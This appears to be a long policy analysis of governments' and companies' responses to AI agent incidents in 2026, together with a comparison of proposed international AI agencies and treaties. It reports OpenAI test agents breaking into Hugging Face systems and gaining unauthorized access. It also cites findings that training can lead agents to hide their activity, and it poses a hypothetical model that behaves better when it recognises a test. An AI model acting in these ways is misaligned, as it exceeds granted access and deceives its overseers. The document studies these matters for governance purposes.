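The first big public response came from inside the industry. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By the next day, the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

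The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, to coincide with world leaders' arrival in New York for the UN General Assembly. The brief made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. But it said that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is an argument for sharing reports internationally.

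In a declaration published the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked companies to have independent experts test their models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) does not mention enforcement, although some press reports described a body that would enforce standards.

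The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries behind the declaration at its launch. Two of the leaders were Finnish, and one was the president of the European Commission. Reports often say 22 countries, apparently because they count leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

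On 22 September Guterres used his farewell address to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI. The same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A day later Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the speeches but thought they didn't go far enough. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

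### The White House, Paris, California and Barbados

A week after rejecting international governance, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will choose, and presumably pay, the auditors themselves.

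Nine governments and nine companies signed a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November. The governments included Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promises to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

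Many of the Paris promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents but have agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

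A week later, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked for a global framework within a year. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms and to learn from serious incidents, while leaving room for different national approaches. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

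| Response | Date in 2026 | Binding? | Reach | What existed before July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' letter | 28 July | No, a request | Sent to Washington, seeks an international effort | Public warnings from AI scientists since 2023 |
| UN panel's brief | 21 September | No, advice | International | The panel itself, created in 2025 |
| Finland and Norway's declaration | 21 September | No, a political statement | International | Proposals for an AI agency since 2023 |
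| Security Council briefing | 23 September | No, a discussion | International | Council debates on AI since 2023 |
| White House Accord | 29 September | No, voluntary | National | Voluntary commitments to the White House since 2023 |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | No, voluntary | International | Company safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 |
| California's suit | 16 November | Only if the state wins | One state against one company | Nothing specific to this case |
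| Guterres's call | 23 November | No, a request | International | His support for an AI agency since 2023 |

None of the international responses is binding. California's lawsuit is the only response that could force anyone to do anything, and it concerns a single company. Because the suit is about events in July, it has to rely mostly on law that already applied then.

### Did the incidents cause any of this?

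The break-in led to California's suit and was the subject of the UN panel's first brief. The incidents also clearly influenced the declaration by Finland and Norway, whose signatories referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) credits the incidents and the insiders' warnings with making AI a major topic at the General Assembly.

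The Paris Declaration built on that text and on the Security Council meeting. Its wording also fits the events of July. OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test, so rules that apply only when a company releases a product would not have covered them. A promise to be able to shut models down during training and internal use would. Its signatories were also continuing earlier work, such as the Seoul commitments and the G7's "Hiroshima process", a set of guidelines for AI developers. (The process takes its name from the city that hosted the G7 in 2023 and has no connection with the "AI Hiroshima" nickname.)

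The evidence that the incidents prompted the insiders' letter is weaker. The letter came out twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but it gives a different reason, in a passage reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It can't have been a public reaction to the British incident, which AISI discovered on the day the letter appeared and disclosed a week later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the growing support for a slowdown to a summer of extraordinary and unsettling leaps in what AI could do. Those leaps make the effect of the incidents hard to measure, because they would have alarmed some people even if the incidents hadn't happened.

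It is also hard to say how much the incidents influenced the White House Accord. Outside auditors are an obvious remedy when a company loses track of its own agents. But seven companies had already promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would let independent experts test their models, and the Trump administration might have sought something similar without the incidents. Guterres had favoured an international agency for three years before he spoke in Barbados.

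The incidents probably changed what officials discussed more than their willingness to accept binding rules. Reporting and outside testing moved up the agenda, as early notification did after Chernobyl. But governments adopted a binding treaty on nuclear accident notification within five months of Chernobyl, and so far they have not adopted one for AI.

### A dangerous technology or a careless company?

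Critics dispute whether the break-in should lead to international rules. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel treated it mainly as a failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They worry that talk of losing control draws attention away from making companies pay for the harm they cause. On this view, California's lawsuit is a better response than a new agency.

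They have a good case that OpenAI was careless. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI agrees that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and Wijk and colleagues found that tasks that were accidentally impossible started much of the trouble. But the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the training methods as a graver problem, because they can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in several companies' models, which supports the panel's view. A Californian court can make OpenAI secure its test systems, but it has much less power over a foreign developer that trains its models in the same way.

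The disagreement affects what kind of rules are likely to follow. If most officials decide that one company made an avoidable mistake, they will probably leave the matter to national courts and regulators.

### Too small a shock, or too much rivalry?

The first of two plausible explanations for the lack of binding international rules is that the shock was too small. Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind a far more serious crisis than a few stolen credentials. If so, the lack of rules is consistent with the theory that disasters produce rules, because what happened in July 2026 was not a disaster.

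Or rivalry may have been the obstacle. AI got about as much diplomatic attention in September as any subject could, with heads of government making speeches and company leaders at the Security Council, and the two most important governments, the United States and China, still agreed to nothing. Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which many of their leaders see a need to slow down but none can risk doing so alone. The two governments may be in the same position. Garton Ash would expect even a much bigger shock to fail to produce an agreement for the same reason.

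Trump's behaviour gives some support to the rivalry explanation. He rejected international governance, then within a week had American companies sign up to new safety commitments. He would have had little reason to do that if he thought the danger trivial. But the commitments were voluntary, and he may object to international oversight in principle, whatever China does.

The Paris Declaration suggests otherwise. Its nine governments are not rivals in the way the United States and China are, and they could have signed a binding agreement to share incident reports, but they made voluntary promises with many exceptions instead. Perhaps they weren't frightened enough. They may also have seen little point in binding themselves while most frontier developers are American or Chinese, in which case the rivalry between those two countries was holding back smaller ones as well.

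It is also early, since most treaties take much longer than the Chernobyl ones did. Both explanations therefore predict roughly what has happened. Suppose someone starts by giving each a 50% chance. If the shock was too small, the chance of seeing no binding treaty by December might be 95%. If rivalry was the obstacle, it might be 99%. By Bayes' rule:

P(rivalry | no treaty) = (0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

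These percentages are guesses, but any reasonable ones would leave the probability close to its starting value. A worse accident could provide stronger evidence. Imagine that an AI system shut down hospitals in several countries, including the United States and China, and that two years later there was still no binding agreement. This outcome might have a 40% chance if the only problem had been that earlier incidents were too small, and a 90% chance if rivalry was the obstacle. The same calculation would then give a probability of about 69% that rivalry was the obstacle.

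Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The UN panel found that more capable agents may be better at hiding their activity, which is one reason to take her seriously.

Some evidence could arrive without another accident. A duty to notify other countries of serious AI incidents would be easy for governments to accept, especially if they could leave out model weights and training methods, so a modest shock should be enough to produce it. If the United States and China still refuse, the size of the shock is a poor explanation, and rivalry or general opposition to international rules becomes more likely. Records of what officials said in private would help show which of those two was the reason, as Soviet cables eventually did for the atomic talks of 1946.

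Another test is whether the countries that are already willing to act turn their promises on testing and reporting into binding duties while the United States and China stay out. They will have several opportunities in 2027, including a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May, reported by Global Issues, and Britain's attempt to agree its Manchester Compact through the G20. If they adopt binding duties, July's shock was big enough to move governments outside the AI race. If they also stop at declarations, it will be harder to blame the lack of binding rules on the United States and China alone.

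## Designs for an AI agency and who would join

The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration asked UN members to explore a new institution for AI but left its design open. Several people had already worked out designs, which range from a UN agency that would mostly collect evidence and help governments write rules to a treaty under which an international council could forbid a company from training a model. The designs also differ on whether to start without the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI.

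### What exists already

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory body convened by Guterres recommended both in September 2024. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations, and the resolution passed by consensus (CSIS, a Washington think tank, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*), so even the United States did not block it at that stage.

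That changed in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members for three years. According to the United Nations record, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and come from every region, UN News (2026) reports. They review research and publish their findings, but they can't enter a laboratory, demand a company's records or use their reports to tell governments which policies to adopt. Their preliminary report of 1 July 2026 found that two countries, evidently the United States and China, hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the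 window to govern* (2026). This concentration matters a great deal for any agency.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a global fund for AI and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. These could be useful, particularly to poorer countries, but none deals with dangerous training runs. Hickok and colleagues, who work at an advocacy group that had proposed a UN panel, consider the UN a leading force in governing AI. Analysts at CSIS were less enthusiastic. They saw the Dialogue mainly as a symbol of political will, based on a text weakened to what all governments would accept. Governments also excluded military AI from the Dialogue.

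Outside the UN, ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in 2024 to link their government AI safety institutes. Belfield lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and can run tests together, which makes it the closest thing to a technical staff that an agency could take over. But the network has no legal right to examine models, so its access depends on what developers or national laws allow.

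Premier Li Qiang proposed China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters, and Xi presented it a year later. Chinese officials have described its work as sharing technology and skills with poorer countries and aligning national rules and technical standards. That description includes no power to inspect Chinese developers or punish members. Its most likely members are the developing countries Xi was addressing, and the United States is very unlikely to join.

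### The American and Chinese positions

On 24 September 2025, the day before the formal launch of the UN's Global Dialogue, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS points out that this was a sharp break with earlier American policy. The first Trump administration had endorsed international AI principles in 2019, and the Biden administration had signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The second Trump administration declined to sign a summit declaration in Paris early in 2025, but its officials had not rejected global governance outright at that point.

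The administration had several reasons, and each would need a different answer. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international efforts favoured burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. It also wanted other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, which would make American rules the default without a treaty. Kratsios dismissed worries about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

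The last of these reasons has probably weakened, as the White House Accord suggests, but Trump still rejected international governance in September 2026. Better evidence of danger doesn't resolve the complaint about Chinese influence and may strengthen it, since an administration that takes AI's power more seriously has more reason to keep control of it.

China takes nearly the opposite position. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should agree on norms and standards by consensus. China also warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In its action plan, published three days after the American one, China treats the UN as the main place for making rules. CSIS interprets this partly as a way to weaken American leadership and win support among developing countries. Ma also attacked "artificially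 imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American controls on chip exports.

China supports a UN body but would probably still object to outsiders examining model weights. If a treaty needed consensus, China, like every other country, could block one that required such inspections. Beijing can therefore praise global governance with little risk of having to accept inspections while Washington is blocking it. If an American president changed course and proposed inspections, China might be the harder government to persuade.

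Direct talks between the United States and China have produced little that an agency could check. Officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible, but it did not provide for inspections or restrict how companies train models. By early December 2026 the two governments still had no binding agreement on frontier AI.

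### An agency for evidence and standards

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the advisory body that recommended the UN panel. They published *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) on 6 July 2026, the day of Cooper's essay and of the first Global Dialogue. They argue, as Cooper does, that guardrails are almost always cheaper to build before a disaster than after one, but unlike her they name the institution they want, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency.

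Their agency would:

- keep a global base of evidence about AI;
- support common standards for testing models, monitoring them and reporting incidents;
- help governments that lack expertise to regulate AI;
- give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks.

The agency would give the network of testing institutes a permanent home and extend its work to countries that can't afford an institute. It would not license every model, and Chesterman and Hall say they are not proposing a world government for AI.

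They would begin with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies. They think countries such as Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could build momentum. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't think the two should be able to block the process at the start.

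This design would be the easiest to set up because members would give up very little. But the agency would have hardly any authority of its own, even though Chesterman and Hall blame the companies for resisting scrutiny and say that voluntary commitments can't replace public authority. A company that refused to share its test results would face only whatever action its national government chose to take. They may expect the agency's powers to grow, as the IAEA's did, but they don't explain why a reluctant government would agree to that.

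They describe the problem mainly as every state's struggle with technology in private hands, and less as a contest between East and West. That is a fair description of Britain or India. It fits the United States less well, because the US government has been promoting its companies' technology abroad and opposing international controls on it.

### An inspectorate backed by chip exports

Belfield tries to supply the missing pressure. In a paper written in September 2024 and posted in 2025, he pairs an "IAEA for AI" with an "NPT for AI". The first, an International AI Agency, would have the same kind of double task as the IAEA, spreading the benefits of frontier AI while checking that nobody develops it unsafely. The second, a Secure Chips Agreement, would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards.

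Belfield took the link between the two from the NPT's export rule. A government that wanted chips would have to accept checks, much as one that wants a reactor accepts safeguards. He thinks chips may suit this purpose well because new generations arrive quickly. A country could stockpile chips, but its developers would fall behind if they couldn't buy newer ones.

National regulators would handle most of the day-to-day regulation. A developer would notify its regulator and submit a risk assessment before a large training run, and might eventually need permission. The agency would harmonise these national systems and monitor whether governments applied them. Unlike the certification scheme modelled on ICAO, it could also examine particular companies and data centres.

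Belfield would build it in five steps:

1. National institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and do joint work.
3. Governments agree common safeguards at the regular AI summits.
4. An agency monitors compliance, at first by checking whether companies have published what they promised.
5. The agency tries out inspections at the largest data centres.

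The chip agreement would develop in parallel, starting with a registry. Belfield thinks the registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Countries would be excluded only at the end. The process could take years or decades. He notes that the IAEA didn't agree its standard model for full inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

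The likely members are the United States and its allies. Belfield sees advantages in including China but expects general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger about export controls, and Western fear of espionage to prevent it. He responds to the objection that this would antagonise China further by arguing that the United States already denies China advanced chips, and his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. He also expects complaints from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips and might see the scheme as another unequal bargain like the NPT.

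Events since 2024 have set the plan back. The institutes test models and share methods, so the first two steps are partly complete. But Belfield's plan requires the United States to agree on safeguards with its allies and then use its power over the chip supply to support an international agency. The current administration wants to sell American technology widely and rejects global governance. Allies could not easily run the chip agreement without the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. Belfield also doubts that East Asian allies could defy Washington on AI while they rely on it for their defence.

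### A framework treaty with four levels of risk

The strictest design comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty on aims and principles, followed by separate protocols with detailed duties. Governments could sign the treaty quickly and negotiate the hard parts one at a time.

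Governments have started with framework conventions before, with mixed results. They signed one on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol cutting ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. They signed another on climate change in 1992 and a protocol with emissions targets in 1997, but the United States never ratified that protocol. A framework makes it easier to begin, but signing one doesn't commit a government to the more expensive obligations in a later protocol.

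For AI, the first protocol would cover catastrophic risks and would divide AI systems into four tiers:

- Negligible risk: no common international rules.
- Manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safety measures exist.

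Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a protocol run by five bodies. A council of governments would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would estimate risks, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. A joint laboratory would do work too risky for competing companies, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to bind every country eventually.

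The tiers could become quite strict. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. They also recommend that officials use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a new model causes a global catastrophe in a year range from one in a million to one in 1,000. The most cautious estimate is ten times the reactor limit, so the model would fail even if most of the experts' estimates were close to one in a million. A limit for AI should arguably be much lower, because damage to a reactor core often harms nobody outside the plant, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues are concerned with disasters that could kill millions or billions of people.

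Cass-Beggs and colleagues think this rule would push developers to improve the science of measuring risk, since better evidence would narrow the range. The rule would also give anyone who wanted to stop a project a reason to defend a high estimate. The commission would face enormous political pressure over numbers that nobody yet knows how to calculate reliably. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing these risks are in their infancy and that much of the technology for monitoring computing power isn't ready.

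A joint laboratory would remove one motive for cutting corners, because there would be no competitor to beat. But companies would have to give up their most valuable work, and governments would have to trust one another with it. Belfield considered a joint project that included China and judged it neither feasible nor desirable. He suggested instead a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, more like the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

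### Altman's American-led forum

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders described an institution that could inspect AI projects and restrict them, but Sam Altman has since moved towards a lighter one. At a summit in India early in 2026, he still said the world might need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*). In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)). On 17 June, Altman raised the idea of a forum at a lunch with G7 leaders in France (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)).

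Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times at the start of July, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main points. Government representatives and independent technical experts in the forum would agree on standards and analyse what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman thought the forum could also act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and restrain the commercial pressure to race.

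The forum's one clear advantage over the other designs is that an American administration might accept it. The United States would lead it, the UN would have no role, and other countries would adopt American technology to take part, which is close to what the administration already wants. Two weeks later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for such a framework in Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

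Enforcement is the obvious gap. SiliconANGLE notes that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, so a laboratory could agree to the standards and race ahead in secret. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer, provided governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Chesterman and Hall object more fundamentally that frontier companies should be heard but should not set the terms on which humanity is governed.

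Another problem with the incentive is that losing access to American AI would worry a country that buys it, but not an American company that makes it. Such a company is the most likely to be running a dangerous project.

### Appeals from politicians

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) was one of two appeals published in the week before world leaders met at the UN in September 2026. It argues that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That organisation is a useful precedent because its inspectors routinely visit privately owned chemical plants. Belfield mentions it as an alternative to the IAEA.

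The other appeal came from Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat who was one of eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, nominated by Tonga. On 16 September she told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) and a fuller Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She warned that a third world war would be fought with AI as well as nuclear weapons. She also said that Trump and Xi were in a sense becoming friends, and that their countries had to agree on the technology's future.

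A-Baki did not describe an agency, and her comparison could mean several things. An exact copy of the NPT's bargain might let the United States and China keep frontier AI and forbid it to Ecuador, Lebanon and Tonga, which is presumably not what she wants. Her emphasis on the two leading powers conflicts with the approach of Chesterman and Hall, who would start without them.

### One dangerous training run under each design

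To see the differences, suppose a company is 40 days into a 100-day training run of 10^27 operations, using about 290,000 H100 chips. Its engineers test a saved copy of the unfinished model and find that the model gives expert help with making a virus more contagious, and that it behaves better when it recognises a test. The managers want to finish the run because a competitor is a few weeks behind. Somebody outside the company has 60 days to find out about the results, decide that the run is too dangerous and make the company stop.

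The existing UN bodies could do very little. The scientific panel might write about the case if it became public, and the Global Dialogue might discuss it at its next annual meeting. A national testing institute could examine the saved copy if the company handed it over.

Chesterman and Hall's agency would improve the chance of learning what the engineers had found, provided that its reporting standards covered models still in training. It could then tell other governments and help them prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratories that make DNA to order, but the company could still finish the training run.

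In Belfield's system, the company would have notified its regulator before the first day. If it had concealed the test results or broken the conditions, the regulator could order a halt, and the agency could check that the regulator had done so. If the government took the company's side, other members could stop selling chips to the country. But the company already has the 290,000 chips it needs, so an export ban would affect its next data centre and do nothing in the next 60 days, unless the chips had a built-in switch that let outsiders turn them off. Belfield leaves that feature for a later stage.

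The CIGI treaty is the only design with an express power to forbid the run. The commission would reassess the model, and the council could order that the company stop the work or transfer it to the joint laboratory. The agency has no police, so the order would go to a government. If the government ignored it, the agency could only recommend how members should respond. The council would also need to decide much faster than most UN bodies do.

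Altman's forum could declare that the run violated its standards. If the company was American, the US government could then act under its own law, but it has already shown that it can do so quickly without a forum. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a time.

The table shows how much the answer depends on where the company is.

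| Design | Run in the United States | Run in China | Run in a Gulf state with imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Warn other governments, if someone reports the run | Same, though a report is less likely unless China joins | Warn others and advise the local regulator |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Rely on the American regulator, with little outside pressure possible | Almost nothing, since China would be outside and already faces chip controls | Threaten to cut off future chips, a serious penalty |
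| CIGI treaty | Forbid the run, if Washington has joined and obeys | Forbid the run, if Beijing has joined and obeys | Forbid the run, with many countries able to apply pressure |
| Altman's forum | Set a standard that Washington may choose to enforce | Little, even if China joins, because it has its own models | Threaten to withhold American AI |

In every case, the government that controls the territory has to order the company to stop, or another government has to frighten it into giving that order. As with aviation-style certification, outsiders could put far more pressure on a Gulf state than on the United States or China, where the training run would most likely take place.

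### Start with the willing, or wait?

CSIS argues against a small start because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology. The panel's figure for computing power implies that a coalition without the United States and China would have at most 10% of the relevant total. Even if the coalition's agency prevented 80% of the dangerous runs on its members' territory, it would prevent at most 8% of the world's dangerous runs (0.8 × 0.1), assuming those runs are spread in proportion to computing power. The true figure would probably be lower, since the largest runs are more concentrated than computing power in general.

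Adding the United States alone would change this a lot. If it had 70 of the 90 percentage points, a coalition that included it could prevent 64% of dangerous runs (0.8 × 0.8). The 70 is only an illustration, but it explains why Belfield wanted American membership so much more than Chinese. The calculation leaves out the American government's likely reply that it won't restrain its own companies while China's carry on.

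Supporters of a small start can point to agreements that survived without one or two major powers, though these cases don't show that a regime can begin if both leaders stay out. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, but the United States belonged from the beginning. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all backed it.

Agreements that began without the major powers have had less effect on the countries that stayed out. In 1997 middle powers and campaigners completed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. It stigmatised the weapon, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. Yet Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and several of its neighbours have since left the treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has dozens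 of members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Frontier AI looks closer to the nuclear case, because the leading countries value it far more than most armies valued landmines.

Waiting for Washington and Beijing also has drawbacks, because nobody can say when they will be ready, and an agency needs years to hire staff, agree on tests and earn trust. Chesterman and Hall expect that waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis. If a crisis suddenly made both governments willing to join, they would be much better off with a working agency than with one that had yet to start work, as the IAEA showed after Chernobyl.

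A coalition could also do harm if it chose its first task badly. Training limits that applied only in Britain, France or Japan would handicap their few frontier developers without restricting the biggest projects. Rules written without the two leading countries might give them an excuse to reject the institution later. Rival clubs could form, with a UN agency, an American forum and a Chinese organisation each promoting its own standards to the same developing countries.

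The proposals hardly discuss how an agency under the UN would include Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips but is not a UN member. China would oppose giving it a seat. The IAEA gets around this by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. A chip registry would need something similar, and China would have to tolerate it.

A coalition could take on the lighter tasks without the United States or China, such as testing models already on sale, comparing results and collecting incident reports. This work would go better with both countries as members, but the coalition has good reason to start now because its members would lose little if the two never joined. A ban on dangerous training runs would do little without them, because very few such runs would take place in the remaining countries.

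## Where AI differs from nuclear technology and aviation

Belfield based his chip agreement on the NPT, and Trager and colleagues based their country certificates on ICAO. Each design will work only if AI resembles the older technology in the ways that made the older rules effective. Critics have pointed out the differences since 2023.

### Four technologies side by side

"Nuclear" covers two industries that governments treat very differently. Governments make bombs in secret, while power companies run reactors under licence.

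| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Nine governments, with contractors | State-owned and private companies | Mostly private manufacturers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium, plutonium, missiles | Reactors and fuel | Aircraft, flights, crashes | Chips, electricity and operations |
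| Who profits | Governments gain security and status, contractors gain orders | Power companies, reactor makers, customers | Airlines, manufacturers, passengers | Developers, chip makers and users in most industries |
| Is the danger agreed? | Yes for the blast, more slowly for the other effects | Mostly, though people dispute how much risk is acceptable | Yes | No |
| How fast it changes | Over decades | Over decades, and a reactor may run for 60 years | A new airliner can take a decade to develop | Within months |
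| What a regulator can withhold | Nuclear material and equipment, from countries without the bomb | A licence or fuel | A certificate or permission to land | Chips, licences and market access, but very little after someone has published the weights |

Nuclear power is probably the closest match. Companies run it for profit, many people benefit, and its worst accidents are rare but cross borders. Hatz found a fairly new group of studies that draw on reactor regulation for ideas about national AI rules. One idea is to require developers to prove that a risk is below a set limit before they proceed, instead of requiring regulators to prove that the risk is above the limit.

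No design has solved the weakness in the row on counting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the material the IAEA measures, so an agency could copy the IAEA's structure and still lack the measurements the IAEA relies on. Inspectors can count chips instead, but the Prague research centre PRCP (2024) warned that the amount of computing power that counts as a "significant quantity" would keep changing.

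Aviation regulators can't measure safety directly either, but airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, enough to produce a meaningful accident rate. The rest of the industry can learn from even a terrible crash. An AI agency would soon have good statistics on small failures but none on catastrophes, so it would have to judge the risk of catastrophe from tests and argument.

### Companies build it

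Private companies own most frontier models, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union owned the medium-range missiles they agreed to scrap in 1987. The companies also know far more about their models than the diplomats who would negotiate limits on them, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the legal authority to examine a private model. Companies also have the money to lobby against limits. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

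*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent. Releasing a model doesn't itself kill anyone, but users may later do great harm with it. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more than one person must agree to a launch. Few comparable limits apply to releasing a model. Gibbons also quotes two other experts who argue that releasing a powerful, improvable technology to the public has no counterpart in nuclear weapons.

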